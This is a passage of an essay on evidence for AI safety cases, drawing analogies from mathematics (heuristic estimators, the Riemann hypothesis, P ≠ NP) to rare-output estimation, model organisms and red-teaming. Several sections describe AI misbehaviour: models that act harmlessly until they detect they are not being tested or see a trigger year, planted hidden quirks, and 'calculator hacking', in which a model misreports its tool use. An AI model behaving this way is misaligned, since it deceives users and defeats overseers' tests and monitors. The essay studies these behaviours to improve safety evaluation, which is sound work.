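The fourth and sixth conditions are informal because nobody has defined exactly when an argument is irrelevant or when it gives a reason to link two quantities. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all six. Their best candidate, cumulant propagation, works through a calculation step by step. It tracks averages, correlations and more complicated relationships, and treats any relationship it has not tracked as zero.

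Assuming that unknown correlations are 0 can give impossible answers. Let X, Y and Z each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and suppose X and Z each have a correlation of 0.9 with Y. If nobody has worked out the correlation between X and Z, the method sets it to 0. Its estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then −1.2, although a square can't be negative. A better guess is that X and Z are related only through Y, which makes their correlation 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and the estimate 0.42. But finding such guesses efficiently is much harder with many quantities.

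### Good arguments and spurious ones

An estimator has to accept the small-divisor correction for twin primes without also accepting bad corrections. If the rule were that anyone may prove a property of the primes and then treat them as a random set with that property, a person could reach any conclusion by choosing the property cleverly. Christiano and colleagues therefore pose the open problem of finding an estimator that accepts a formal version of the twin prime argument and keeps roughly the same answer whatever further arguments an adversary adds.

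Even valid arguments can mislead if someone chooses which ones to present. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and nobody knows which, so the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has made the estimate worse. With a long enough sum, someone who reveals only the positive terms can make the error arbitrarily large.

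Letting two sides argue does not always fix this. In one example, the positive terms of an infinite sum are twice as large as the negative ones but half as common. The side arguing for a high total gains more from each term it reveals, so the estimate rises without limit even though the true sum is finite. The developer writing a safety case also chooses which arguments to include, so reviewers should ask how the developer found the arguments and which ones were left out, as well as whether each is valid.

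*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* adds the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could tell that the next argument would probably raise its estimate, it should have raised the estimate already. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a smaller set contained in Π. The principle then requires

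**G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′)**

In the square root example, the current estimate is 90, so the best guess for the estimate after learning the first digit should also be 90.

An estimator could trivially satisfy this equation by treating questions about its own output as a special case. The paper therefore also considers a more objective requirement, that errors average to zero over a known collection of problems and are uncorrelated with chosen predictors. But for one natural problem, estimating the average product of several correlated quantities, the paper proves that computing an accurate estimate of a simple (linear) form is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logical puzzle. Approximate accuracy is possible in some cases.

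### The no-coincidence principle for circuits

Heuristic estimators can be reliable only if, when an independence assumption fails, somebody could point out why. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations that never send two different inputs to the same output.

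Some circuits that convert 3n bits into 3n bits have the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If a circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so there should be about 1,024 such cases. The chance of none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, so a circuit with this property almost certainly has it for a reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it because the final zeros become ones.

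The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a short piece of advice about its structure, and that meets two requirements. For every circuit with the property, some advice makes the program accept. For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. The lower figure allows advice that makes the property plausible without proving it.

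Nobody has proved the conjecture, and the Alignment Research Center suspects that standard mathematics can neither prove nor refute it. If the conjecture turned out to be false, the organisation might stop believing that all surprising behaviour in a neural network has an explanation, and might change its research direction.

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) asked when a neural network with random weights gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs. For very wide networks with suitable settings, this happens exactly when the activation function, the nonlinear operation that each artificial neuron applies, averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The popular function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, meets this condition only with a constant subtracted from it. Random networks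 that meet the condition could replace circuits in the conjecture. The result does not cover trained networks, whose weights are far from random.

### Estimating rare outputs of a language model

The rule of three shows that passing n tests reveals little about failures much rarer than one in n. Low probability estimation tries to do better by using information about an AI model's internal workings. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set up the first benchmark for such estimates in language models. They used simple rules to generate random text, such as fragments of Python code ending in a colon, and asked how often a model would choose a particular unlikely token (a word or part of a word) next.

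The true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured them by running each model on more than 4 billion inputs. Each estimation method was allowed only 65,536 runs, too few to see most of the target tokens even once. They compared two approaches:

- Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the rare output likely, and then corrects for having favoured them. If the search makes an input 1,000 times more common than it should be, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a case.
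- Activation extrapolation studies the numbers inside the model without having to find an input that triggers the output. The main version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the model's final internal state into two parts for every input. It presumes that the parts are independent and combines each first part with each second part, so 65,536 real cases yield more than 4 billion artificial ones.

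Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q of a true probability p with the formula p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where lower scores are better. An estimate that is ten times too low scores 6.7 and one that is ten times too high scores only 1.4, so the formula suits a setting where missing a danger is the worse mistake. Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which relies on the presumption of independence, did better than ordinary sampling and a simple bell-curve estimate, but worse than both importance sampling methods, which use a direct search.

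Search fails when nobody can find a triggering input, a limitation that may not show up in this benchmark. For example, the cryptographic hash function SHA-256 scrambles data into a string of 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output, but anyone can estimate that a random input does so with probability 1/2²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random. An AI model might respond to a trigger that is just as hard to find.

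Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, examined why the independence method goes wrong. It makes the two parts of the internal state uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, especially in their extreme values. The method mostly overestimated the probability of rare outputs. Parulekar and Liu instead approached the rare event in stages. If one internal state in ten passes the first threshold, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on for eight thresholds, the final probability is one in 100 million, although no stage involves a rare event.

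When the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the staged method did better than the older one on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the older method could score better because it tended to overestimate. For a safety case, a method that errs in a known direction may be more useful than one that is more accurate on average, provided that the direction stays the same on larger models, which nobody has shown.

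The best results so far come from untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) applied an improved form of cumulant propagation to simple networks with random weights. They proved that for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently wide network, the method reaches a given high accuracy with less computation than sampling. In one experiment, they gave it about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs. Its typical error was under 30% even for events 100 times rarer than one in 5,695, where sampling does worse than guessing zero. But the advantage can disappear in deeper networks, and trained networks remain an open problem.

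Wu and Hilton tested models far simpler than the most capable AI systems. Their largest model had four layers, its inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, and the behaviour they studied was a single token. A harmful plan by a coding agent could involve thousands of tokens and many actions on outside systems. The researchers could also check their estimates by brute force, which is impossible for the failures that matter most. Even if a method works on the benchmark, a safety case would still need evidence that the method's errors do not grow with the size of the model or the length of the behaviour.

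### Deceptive models and the presumption of independence

Independence seems least safe to assume for a model that behaves well until it detects an opportunity to do harm. Training has shaped all of the model's parts together, and its harmful behaviour may require many of them to act at once. Suppose a harmful act needs five internal conditions, each of which holds for one input in 100. Assuming independence gives a probability of one in 10 billion. But if all five conditions hold whenever the model classifies an input as not being a test, and it does so for one input in 100, the true probability is also one in 100, which is 100 million times the estimate.

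Supporters reply that assuming independence is only a starting point. An argument that described the common cause of the five conditions would raise the estimate, and if the no-coincidence principle is right, such an argument should exist. They also think ordinary testing fares worse. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests that resemble today's inputs would never trigger the change. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of catastrophe over a range of inputs wide enough to include any that the model could meet in use, even if each had only a tiny probability.

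The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which a researcher wrote in a personal capacity, explains that the organisation's methods differ from testing because they never rely on the assumption that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose 600 of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers below 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. Sampling would give an estimate of 60% for all numbers below 2³⁰. ARC's approach starts from a presumption of 50% and corrects only for the 1,000 numbers examined, so the estimate changes by about one part in 10 million. This caution makes sense for a model that may behave differently when tested, but it discards good evidence when the sample is fair. Christiano and colleagues accept that realistic reasoning needs both approaches.

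Finding the argument that reveals the common cause is the harder part of the reply. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that studying its code reveals no more than running it would. If a harmful behaviour were hidden in a model's weights this way, nobody could find it by inspecting the finished model. The organisation therefore hopes to monitor training and record each piece of structure as it forms. The same researcher concedes that they do not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type.

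*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by a former ARC researcher who became sceptical of the whole programme, raises a further difficulty. If some features of a trained network have no explanation, it is unclear which ones an estimator has to explain. The objection to presuming independence in a deceptive model therefore stands for now. The reply to it describes what a future estimator should do, and no current method can do this for a trained model of realistic size.

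Developers who multiply probabilities in a safety case can still test the presumption of independence by counting how often conditions hold together, just as counts of twin primes test the random model. If five conditions are independent and each holds for one input in 100, any two of them should hold together for one input in 10,000, or about 100 times in a million inputs. A count of several thousand would show that the multiplication is wrong. A count near 100 would be good evidence for independence among inputs like those in the test, but if the model recognised all of them as tests, the common cause would have had no chance to operate.

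## Arguments from analogous cases

An argument from analogy uses a known fact about one thing to support a claim about something similar. AI developers argue this way when they expect a new model to behave much like the last one. George Pólya observed that mathematicians also reason this way, finding a conjecture more credible when an analogous one turns out to be true.

Pólya's tentative explanation, according to Gowers, is that A and B may both follow from a more general statement, H. Suppose a mathematician gives H a 30% chance of being true, and gives A and B independent 40% chances if H is false. A and B then each have a 58% chance overall (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4). Proving B raises the probability of H to about 52% (0.3 / 0.58) and that of A to about 71%.

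Now suppose H also implies a third statement, C, and someone disproves C. H must then be false, and the probability of A drops to 40%, lower than before anyone had proved B. But some peculiarity of C may give mathematicians a reason to expect it to behave differently from A and B. They can then replace H with a narrower statement that covers A and B but not C, and A keeps some of its support.

### What makes an analogy good

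Counting shared features is a poor way to judge an analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of life on Mars. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple organisms could live on Mars too. Mars resembles Antarctica more closely today than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was probably warmer. But cold makes life harder, so the extra similarity counts against life there today.

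The philosopher Paul Bartha proposes two requirements for an argument from analogy. In the known case, something must connect the shared features to the conclusion, such as a cause, a proof or a strong correlation. There must also be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, and no known difference that would break it.

Among rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, among boxes with a given surface area, the cube should have the largest volume. Bartha would look at how the result for rectangles is proved. One proof uses the fact that two positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. The same is true of three positive numbers. If a box has sides x, y and z, its faces have areas xy, yz and zx. These add up to half the surface area, and their product is the square of the volume. The volume is therefore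 largest when the three areas are equal, which makes the box a cube. The reasoning for rectangles carries over completely to boxes, so the analogy leads to a proof.

John Norton, another philosopher, doubts that any general test of analogies can work. He thinks each analogy depends on a particular fact that covers both cases, a view that Bartha discusses in *Norton's material theory of analogy* (2020). For instance, Galileo saw points of light on the Moon ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight and inferred that they were mountaintops. His inference was sound because light and shadow work the same way on the Moon as on Earth. According to the encyclopedia, however, Norton's approach gives little guidance when nobody knows whether such a fact exists. Safety reviewers usually don't know, so Bartha's two questions are probably more useful to them.

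### The Riemann hypothesis and its relatives

Decades ago, mathematicians proved statements similar to the Riemann hypothesis about other zeta functions. Some of these come from arithmetic with a finite set of numbers. In arithmetic modulo 5, for example, one keeps only the remainder after dividing by 5. The equation y² = x³ + x + 1 then has eight solutions, and mathematicians add one "point at infinity" to make nine. The zeros of the corresponding zeta function are the values of s that satisfy

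**1 + 3T + 5T² = 0, where T = 1/5ˢ**

The 3 is the difference between the nine points and 5 + 1, the number expected on average. Because 3² is less than 4 × 5, the two solutions for T are complex numbers of equal size. Their product is 1/5, so each has size 1/√5. The real part of s is therefore exactly 1/2, which puts the zeros on the line in Riemann's hypothesis. If the difference were 5, the solutions would have unequal sizes and the zeros would be off the line.

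André Weil proved in the 1940s that the zeros lie on this line for all curves over finite number systems, and mathematicians extended his result to a much larger class in the 1970s. Franklin quotes Harold Edwards, who wrote in 1974 that these results gave "some of the best reasons for believing" the Riemann hypothesis. Franklin adds that some experts found the analogy less close.

Another relative of the zeta function behaves differently. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn studied the function

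**f(s) = 1 + c/2ˢ − c/3ˢ − 1/4ˢ + 0/5ˢ + 1/6ˢ + …**

where c is about 0.284 and the numerators repeat every five terms. The Riemann zeta function has the same form, with every numerator equal to 1. Both functions have a symmetry that relates their values at s and 1 − s, and both have infinitely many zeros on the line. But the Davenport–Heilbronn function also has zeros off the line. The first is at a height of about 85.7, above several dozen zeros that lie on the line.

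The important difference is that the Riemann zeta function can be written as a product with one factor for each prime. When the real part of s is greater than 1,

**1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + … = 1/(1 − 1/2ˢ) × 1/(1 − 1/3ˢ) × 1/(1 − 1/5ˢ) × …**

A sum of fractions with denominators 1^s, 2^s, 3^s and so on can be written as an Euler product, which has one factor for each prime, only if the numerator over 6^s equals the numerator over 2^s times the numerator over 3^s. The Riemann zeta function meets this condition because all its numerators are 1. The Davenport–Heilbronn function does not, because its numerators over 2^s and 3^s are about 0.284 and −0.284, which multiply to about −0.08, while its numerator over 6^s is 1. None of the factors in an Euler product is zero, so the Riemann zeta function has no zeros where the real part of s exceeds 1, whereas the Davenport–Heilbronn function has infinitely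 many there.

The example refutes the general statement that every function with this symmetry has its zeros on the line. It does not refute a narrower statement that also requires an Euler product, and that statement still covers both the Riemann zeta function and Weil's functions. Adding this requirement was not arbitrary, because the product connects the zeta function to the primes. But nobody had shown that symmetry and a product together force the zeros onto the line, so the narrower statement was itself a conjecture.

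Bartha's second requirement helps explain why experts differed about Weil's results. Weil's proof used the geometry of a surface formed from pairs of points on the curve, and nobody knew of a suitable counterpart for the ordinary whole numbers. The proof provided a very clear connection in the known case, but it was uncertain whether that connection could carry over to the whole numbers.

### Graph isomorphism and factoring

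Much of internet security depends on the assumption that it is hard to find two large primes from their product. Gowers wrote in 2023 that most experts believed this, but much less firmly than they believed the P ≠ NP conjecture, which says that some problems with easily checked answers are hard to solve. They were cautious partly because there was a fast algorithm for a different problem.

The graph isomorphism problem is to decide whether two networks of n points are identical except for the labels on their points. By 2017 László Babai had shown that a computer can solve it in quasipolynomial time, which grows far more slowly than exponential time. For example, when n is 1,024, the quasipolynomial function n raised to the power log₂ n equals 2¹⁰⁰, while the exponential function 2ⁿ equals 2¹⁰²⁴.

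According to Gowers, the two problems are similar because people can check a "no" answer as well as a "yes" answer for both. To show that a number has no factor below 1,000, someone can list its prime factors, and a computer can quickly confirm that they are prime and multiply to the number. For networks, the known check involves chance. A sceptic secretly picks one of the two networks, shuffles its labels and asks an expert which one it was. The expert can always tell if the networks are different, but can only guess if they are the same, and so will soon make a mistake when the test is repeated. The hardest problems of this type, called NP-complete, probably do not have such checks.

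Before Babai's result, someone might have argued that natural problems of this kind must be hard if they had resisted decades of work. His algorithm was a counterexample, which made this argument that factoring is hard much weaker. Factoring had also produced surprises. The best methods take time roughly exponential in the cube root of the number of digits, which is 10 for a 1,000-digit number.

The analogy gives much less reason to think that factoring is easy. Babai's algorithm uses the symmetries of networks, and nothing comparable was known for products of primes. Existing software also already solved almost every graph isomorphism problem that arose in practice, whereas no known program on ordinary computers could factor products of two large, randomly chosen primes. It therefore seems reasonable that Babai's result somewhat lowered confidence that factoring is hard, without reversing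 the general opinion.

### Earlier models as evidence about new ones

An AI developer usually has a long record of its previous model in use, but only test results for the new one. The record is good evidence about the new model if whatever caused the old model's behaviour is also present in the new one. This is plausible when the two models have similar training and users. A new stage of training, new tools or a greater tendency to persist at a task could make the record unreliable as evidence about the new model.

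*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) tested how well such evidence predicts misbehaviour. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, such as producing sexual content or deceiving users about the use of tools. The simplest forecast for GPT-5.4 was that each kind would be as common as with the previous model, GPT-5.2, but 11 of the 20 rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

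The researchers compared this forecast with a simulation. They took real conversations with earlier models, cut each off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They then counted the misbehaviour in these replies. Across the project, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

The simulation forecast the rates of 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour better than the previous model's record did, but it was no better on average by the score the researchers had chosen in advance. It was closer for eight of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only three of the nine that changed less. The previous model's record was therefore a good guide when rates changed little, but a developer can't know in advance how much they will change.

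The simulation's largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, so the record of the model before GPT-5.1 would have contained no sign of it.

The simulation itself relies on an analogy, because it assumes that people will have similar conversations with the new model as they had with older models. This assumption held up fairly well. When Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release and on older ones, the misbehaviour rates differed by at most a factor of about 2.5. The biggest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated software environment and the real one.

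A safety case could allow for such errors with a margin. Suppose RobotCorp's old coding agent made harmful changes at a tenth of the rate the company can tolerate. If the new agent made them five times as often, the rate would still be acceptable, but a 21-fold increase would not be. A margin helps less with failures that the old model never had the ability or persistence to produce. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built to work for long periods showed failures that earlier models had not shown and existing tests had not captured.

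### Model organisms as evidence about ordinary models

Researchers use model organisms to test whether a method can detect a trait they have planted. A safety case might then argue that the method would also have found the trait in the developer's own model. This follows only if the trait leaves similar traces inside both models. But an organism typically gets its trait from brief training on a narrow set of examples, whereas an ordinary model might acquire it gradually, along with everything else it learns. Organisms may also be too easy to catch. *AuditBench* (2026) notes that organisms which confess when asked are poor stand-ins for models that conceal their behaviour.

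In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) examined whether results carry over even from one model organism to another. They trained 61 organisms from two small language models. Each had one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts. They instilled each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They also made 96 "students" by training clean models on the outputs of models that already had a quirk.

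One detection method was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The table shows how often the oracle identified the quirk.

| How the organism acquired its quirk | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods together | 41.1% |
| Changes to the preference data in the model's original training | 10.8% |
| Learning from a teacher trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
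| Learning from a teacher trained on documents about the quirk | 21.7% |
| Learning from a teacher trained on pairs of better and worse answers | 5.6% |

A developer who tested the oracle only on directly trained organisms would have greatly overestimated how well it works on the students. Changing the order of an organism's training data made little difference, so the gaps are unlikely to be accidents of a single training run. No training method consistently produced the easiest organisms, and the ranking changed with the quirk, the detection method and the underlying model.

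The study used two small base models and did not test models that had developed a harmful trait on their own, but it still seriously weakens the argument that results from model organisms apply to ordinary models. If a result does not carry over between two organisms with the same quirk, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to a model whose trait arose quite differently.

A developer can't assume that organisms err in a known direction. The lower success rate for changes made within the original training suggests that standard organisms are too easy. But Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that organisms can also make a method look worse than it is. They studied 80 organisms that each followed a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The original training had damaged the organisms, whose conversation scores were 86% of the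 base model's and whose score for natural-looking reasoning was only 47%.

Wang and colleagues retrained the 80 organisms with a gentler method, which repaired much of the damage. They then tried the logit lens, which translates a model's internal activity into the words it points towards. Its results improved most on the organisms whose general abilities had recovered most. The researchers found a similar pattern in 19 organisms from Szablewski and colleagues' collection. A developer therefore can't treat a result on a single organism as a best case or a worst case without knowing how the training affected the method.

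Some findings do carry over. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compared three model organisms trained separately on harmful data. The training shifted their internal activity in nearly the same direction, with a similarity score of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes of the same kind. Training on harmful financial data also made misaligned answers to medical questions more likely, and training on harmful medical data had a smaller effect of the same kind on financial questions. The paper's explanation is that the training draws on a structure that already exists in the model. Such a structure is the kind of common cause Bartha's account requires, although a model that became misaligned in ordinary training might not use the same one.

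Researchers could test this more directly with misbehaviour that nobody planted, such as calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. OpenAI could train a model organism to do the same and see whether detection methods work equally well on both models. A match would support only conclusions about similar traits, but the test would compare an organism with an ordinary model instead of with another organism.

### Arguments borrowed from aircraft and reactors

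The use of safety cases for AI rests partly on an argument from analogy. Feakins and colleagues set out the argument that AI developers should write safety cases because hazardous industries have long used them and have techniques that could be adapted to AI. They point out that the argument fails if developers adopt the name without the techniques.

The analogy also assumes that safety cases work well in the older industries. Feakins and colleagues describe a known problem in those industries, "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. Aviation's good safety record may owe more to careful design and accident investigation than to the documents that describe them. If so, AI developers who copied only the documents would miss the practices that make aircraft safe.

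Whether a technique carries over depends on why it works. Before an aircraft enters service, engineers test what happens when a bird hits a propeller. This works because they understand how the impact causes damage, and the propeller they test is the same kind as the one that will fly. When researchers test whether an AI model will help with a cyberattack, they understand much less about how the model produces its answers, and the model may behave differently if it recognises the test.

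A hazard log, which lists possible sources of harm and the steps taken against each one, should be easier to borrow because it is useful even when engineers don't understand exactly how a system works. Feakins and colleagues sketch a case that covers two hazards, deceptive behaviour by the model and help with weapons of mass destruction, and records the controls during development, at release and afterwards. The log cannot include a hazard that nobody has thought of, but a reactor's hazard log has the same limitation.

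British safety law also requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company has to keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues suggest that this could help with AI, where multiplying probability by severity gives no sensible answer if the harm might be the end of humanity. But a company still has to estimate how much risk each extra measure would remove. Reactor engineers can often do this from the failure rates of valves and pumps. RobotCorp could make a similar estimate for the software that enforces its access rules, but it has no comparable data on how much another month of safety training would reduce its agent's skill at getting round those rules.

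## Failed attempts at refutation and fit with other results

Mathematicians trust a conjecture more when capable people have tried and failed to refute it, and when it agrees with results that other people reached in different ways. AI developers use both kinds of evidence. They report what red teams could not do when attacking a model before release, and they point out when several studies of a model lead to the same conclusion.

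### How much a failed search is worth

A failed search for counterexamples works like a clean run of tests, for which the likelihood ratio is 1 / (1 − d). Here d is the search's detection power, the probability that it would find a counterexample if one exists. If someone gives a claim a probability of p beforehand, a failed search raises it to

**p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))**

Starting from 50%, a failed search with d = 0.9 raises the probability to 91%. With d = 0.2 it rises only to 56%.

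Reviewers seldom know d, the probability that a search would find a counterexample if one existed. If they think 0.9 and 0.2 are equally likely values of d, the average chance of missing a counterexample is 45%, and a failed search raises their confidence in the claim from 50% to 69%.

Repeated failures to find a counterexample add evidence only if the searches differ. If a counterexample exists and two independent searches each have a 50% chance of finding it (d = 0.5), there is a 75% chance that at least one will. If the second team uses the first team's methods and would miss the same things, the chance stays at 50%, however long the second team works.

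### The thousands of tests of P ≠ NP

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer that quickly. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed list is easy because it only means looking up 44,850 pairs. But nobody knows how to find such a group significantly faster than by trying every possible group of 300.

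The general version of this task is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to it. Most experts believe that none of these problems has a fast algorithm, and therefore that P ≠ NP.

Gowers quotes an argument for P ≠ NP from Scott Aaronson's *P ?= NP* (2017). Researchers have shown that thousands of problems are NP-complete and have found fast algorithms for thousands of others. If any problem belonged to both groups, P would equal NP. Each new result could therefore have refuted P ≠ NP, but no problem has ever been found in both groups. Aaronson describes the groups as separated by an "invisible fence".

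Sometimes the groups come very close. In the NP-complete problem 3-SAT, the task is to set true-or-false variables so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause names three conditions, at least one of which must be met. A clause fails for only one of the eight possible settings of its three variables, so random settings satisfy 7/8 (87.5%) of the clauses on average, and a fast algorithm can always achieve about that. Johan Håstad proved that a fast algorithm guaranteeing any higher share, even 87.6%, would imply P = NP.

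Aaronson's *The Scientific Case for P≠NP* gives another example, Set Cover, where the goal is to choose as few sets as possible that together contain all of n items. A simple method, repeatedly choosing the set that adds the most new items, never needs more than about ln n times the smallest possible number of sets. A fast method that did noticeably better would again imply P = NP.

The number of problems overstates the evidence, because the tests are far from independent. All NP-complete problems can be translated into one another, so failing to solve the thousandth is partly the same failure as failing to solve the first. P might also equal NP because of an algorithm that is extremely complicated or takes time n¹⁰⁰⁰, which researchers using familiar methods would have missed every time. Fortnow, who firmly believes that P ≠ NP, accepts that P could equal NP with an algorithm too slow to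 use. For such an algorithm, d may be close to zero no matter how many problems people classify.

The close calls are better evidence. If P ≠ NP, there may well be a real boundary at 7/8, which would explain why algorithms reach that figure from below and hardness proofs reach it from above. If P = NP, there is no boundary, and the exact match needs another explanation. One possibility is that 7/8 is the limit of known methods and better ones would exceed it. Nobody can rule this out, but this explanation would also have to account for similar matches in many unrelated problems.

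P ≠ NP has also gained support from an analogous theorem. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) calls this a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The theorem concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent, whose formulas differ only in some plus and minus signs. A circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the determinant efficiently, but the new proofs show that any such circuit for the permanent must grow faster than every polynomial. The theorem covers only algebraic circuits, so a different kind of algorithm could in principle still show that P = NP.

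### Consequences proved without the Riemann hypothesis

Gowers relates two reasons that the number theorist Peter Sarnak gave for believing the Riemann hypothesis without a proof. The first is that mathematicians had derived a huge number of interesting consequences from it. The second is that they had later proved a significant number of these consequences without assuming the hypothesis, and had disproved none.

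Sarnak (2004), in *Problems of the Millennium*, describes how Hardy and Littlewood assumed a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis and showed that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. Ivan Vinogradov later proved this without the assumption. If he had instead found infinitely many exceptions, the generalised hypothesis would have been false.

This one success adds little support under Pólya's rule, because the random model of the primes also predicts the result, which makes it unsurprising. Many confirmations in different areas add more.

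Sarnak's other reason involved a surprising prediction about the zeros of the zeta function, which appear to be spaced like the eigenvalues of a large random matrix. A random matrix is a table of random numbers, and its eigenvalues describe how it stretches space. Mathematicians understand random matrices quite well and used them to predict detailed patterns among the zeros, which computer calculations then confirmed. This is impressive support for some deep theory of the zeros, but it supports the Riemann hypothesis only to the extent that such a theory would imply it.

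Gowers also reports an argument from his colleague Aled Walker. Mathematicians had proved that at least 40% of the zeros lie on the line where Riemann's hypothesis places them all. Walker thought this was stronger evidence for the hypothesis than the percentage may suggest, because a set arising so naturally should lie either entirely on the line or scattered around it. The Davenport–Heilbronn function, described in the previous section, weakens his argument because it has infinitely many zeros on the line and others off it. But it is less natural, with no Euler product to connect it to the primes.

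### A consistent web built on a false assumption

Results can fit together and still depend on a false assumption. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which is stronger than P ≠ NP. It states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Over the next 27 years researchers used it to derive lower limits on the time needed for many other problems. For instance, if ETH is true, no algorithm can find k mutual friends in a network much faster than by trying every group of k people.

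In October 2026 OpenAI refuted ETH by finding an algorithm for 3-SAT whose running time grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every positive c. Anthropic then published its own refutation, as Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In the same month Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted two other popular assumptions, about 3SUM (finding three numbers that add up to zero) and shortest paths in networks.

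The results derived from ETH had never contradicted one another, but this was hardly evidence for ETH. They could conflict only if ETH contradicted itself or something already proved. Nearly all of them had the form "if ETH is true, this problem takes a long time", and people generally had no other way to prove the conclusion. The Riemann hypothesis had better support because mathematicians confirmed some of its consequences independently. The number of independent confirmations is therefore a better measure of support than the number of results that agree.

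The main evidence for ETH was that nobody had found a much faster algorithm for 3-SAT, but that search turned out to have little chance of finding OpenAI's algorithm. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the version with the best theoretical speed is no better than trying every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a problem that large, so people who tested faster programs on real problems could never have come across the algorithm.

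Fortnow points out that the failure of ETH does not make its consequences false. Finding k mutual friends may still be as hard as people thought, but their argument for this no longer holds. The refutation also does not disprove P ≠ NP, since the new algorithm is still far slower than polynomial time.

Safety cases can have the same weakness. RobotCorp might find that its agent fails at stealth, rarely deceives its monitors and makes no attempt to influence employees. If all three results come from tests that assume the agent behaves the same way in real use, they could all be wrong for the same reason, so they support one another less than they seem to. An independent check of that assumption would be more useful than a dozen further tests that rely on it.

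### How cryptographers treat hardness assumptions

Cryptography is the closest practical precedent for a safety case that relies on failed refutation. Its security proofs depend on the assumption that certain problems are hard, and the main evidence for that assumption is that people have tried to solve them and failed.

Cryptographers have good habits for testing such assumptions. They state the problem exactly, publish it, and invite anyone to attack it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs public competitions in which experts spend years attacking each other's proposals before it adopts a standard. Experts also check the attacks. In April 2024 Yilei Chen announced a quantum algorithm that threatened a widely used assumption. Olejnik reports in *Shockwaves in security community, but post-quantum cryptography not broken after all* that Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick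 independently found a mistake in one step, and that Chen withdrew the claim.

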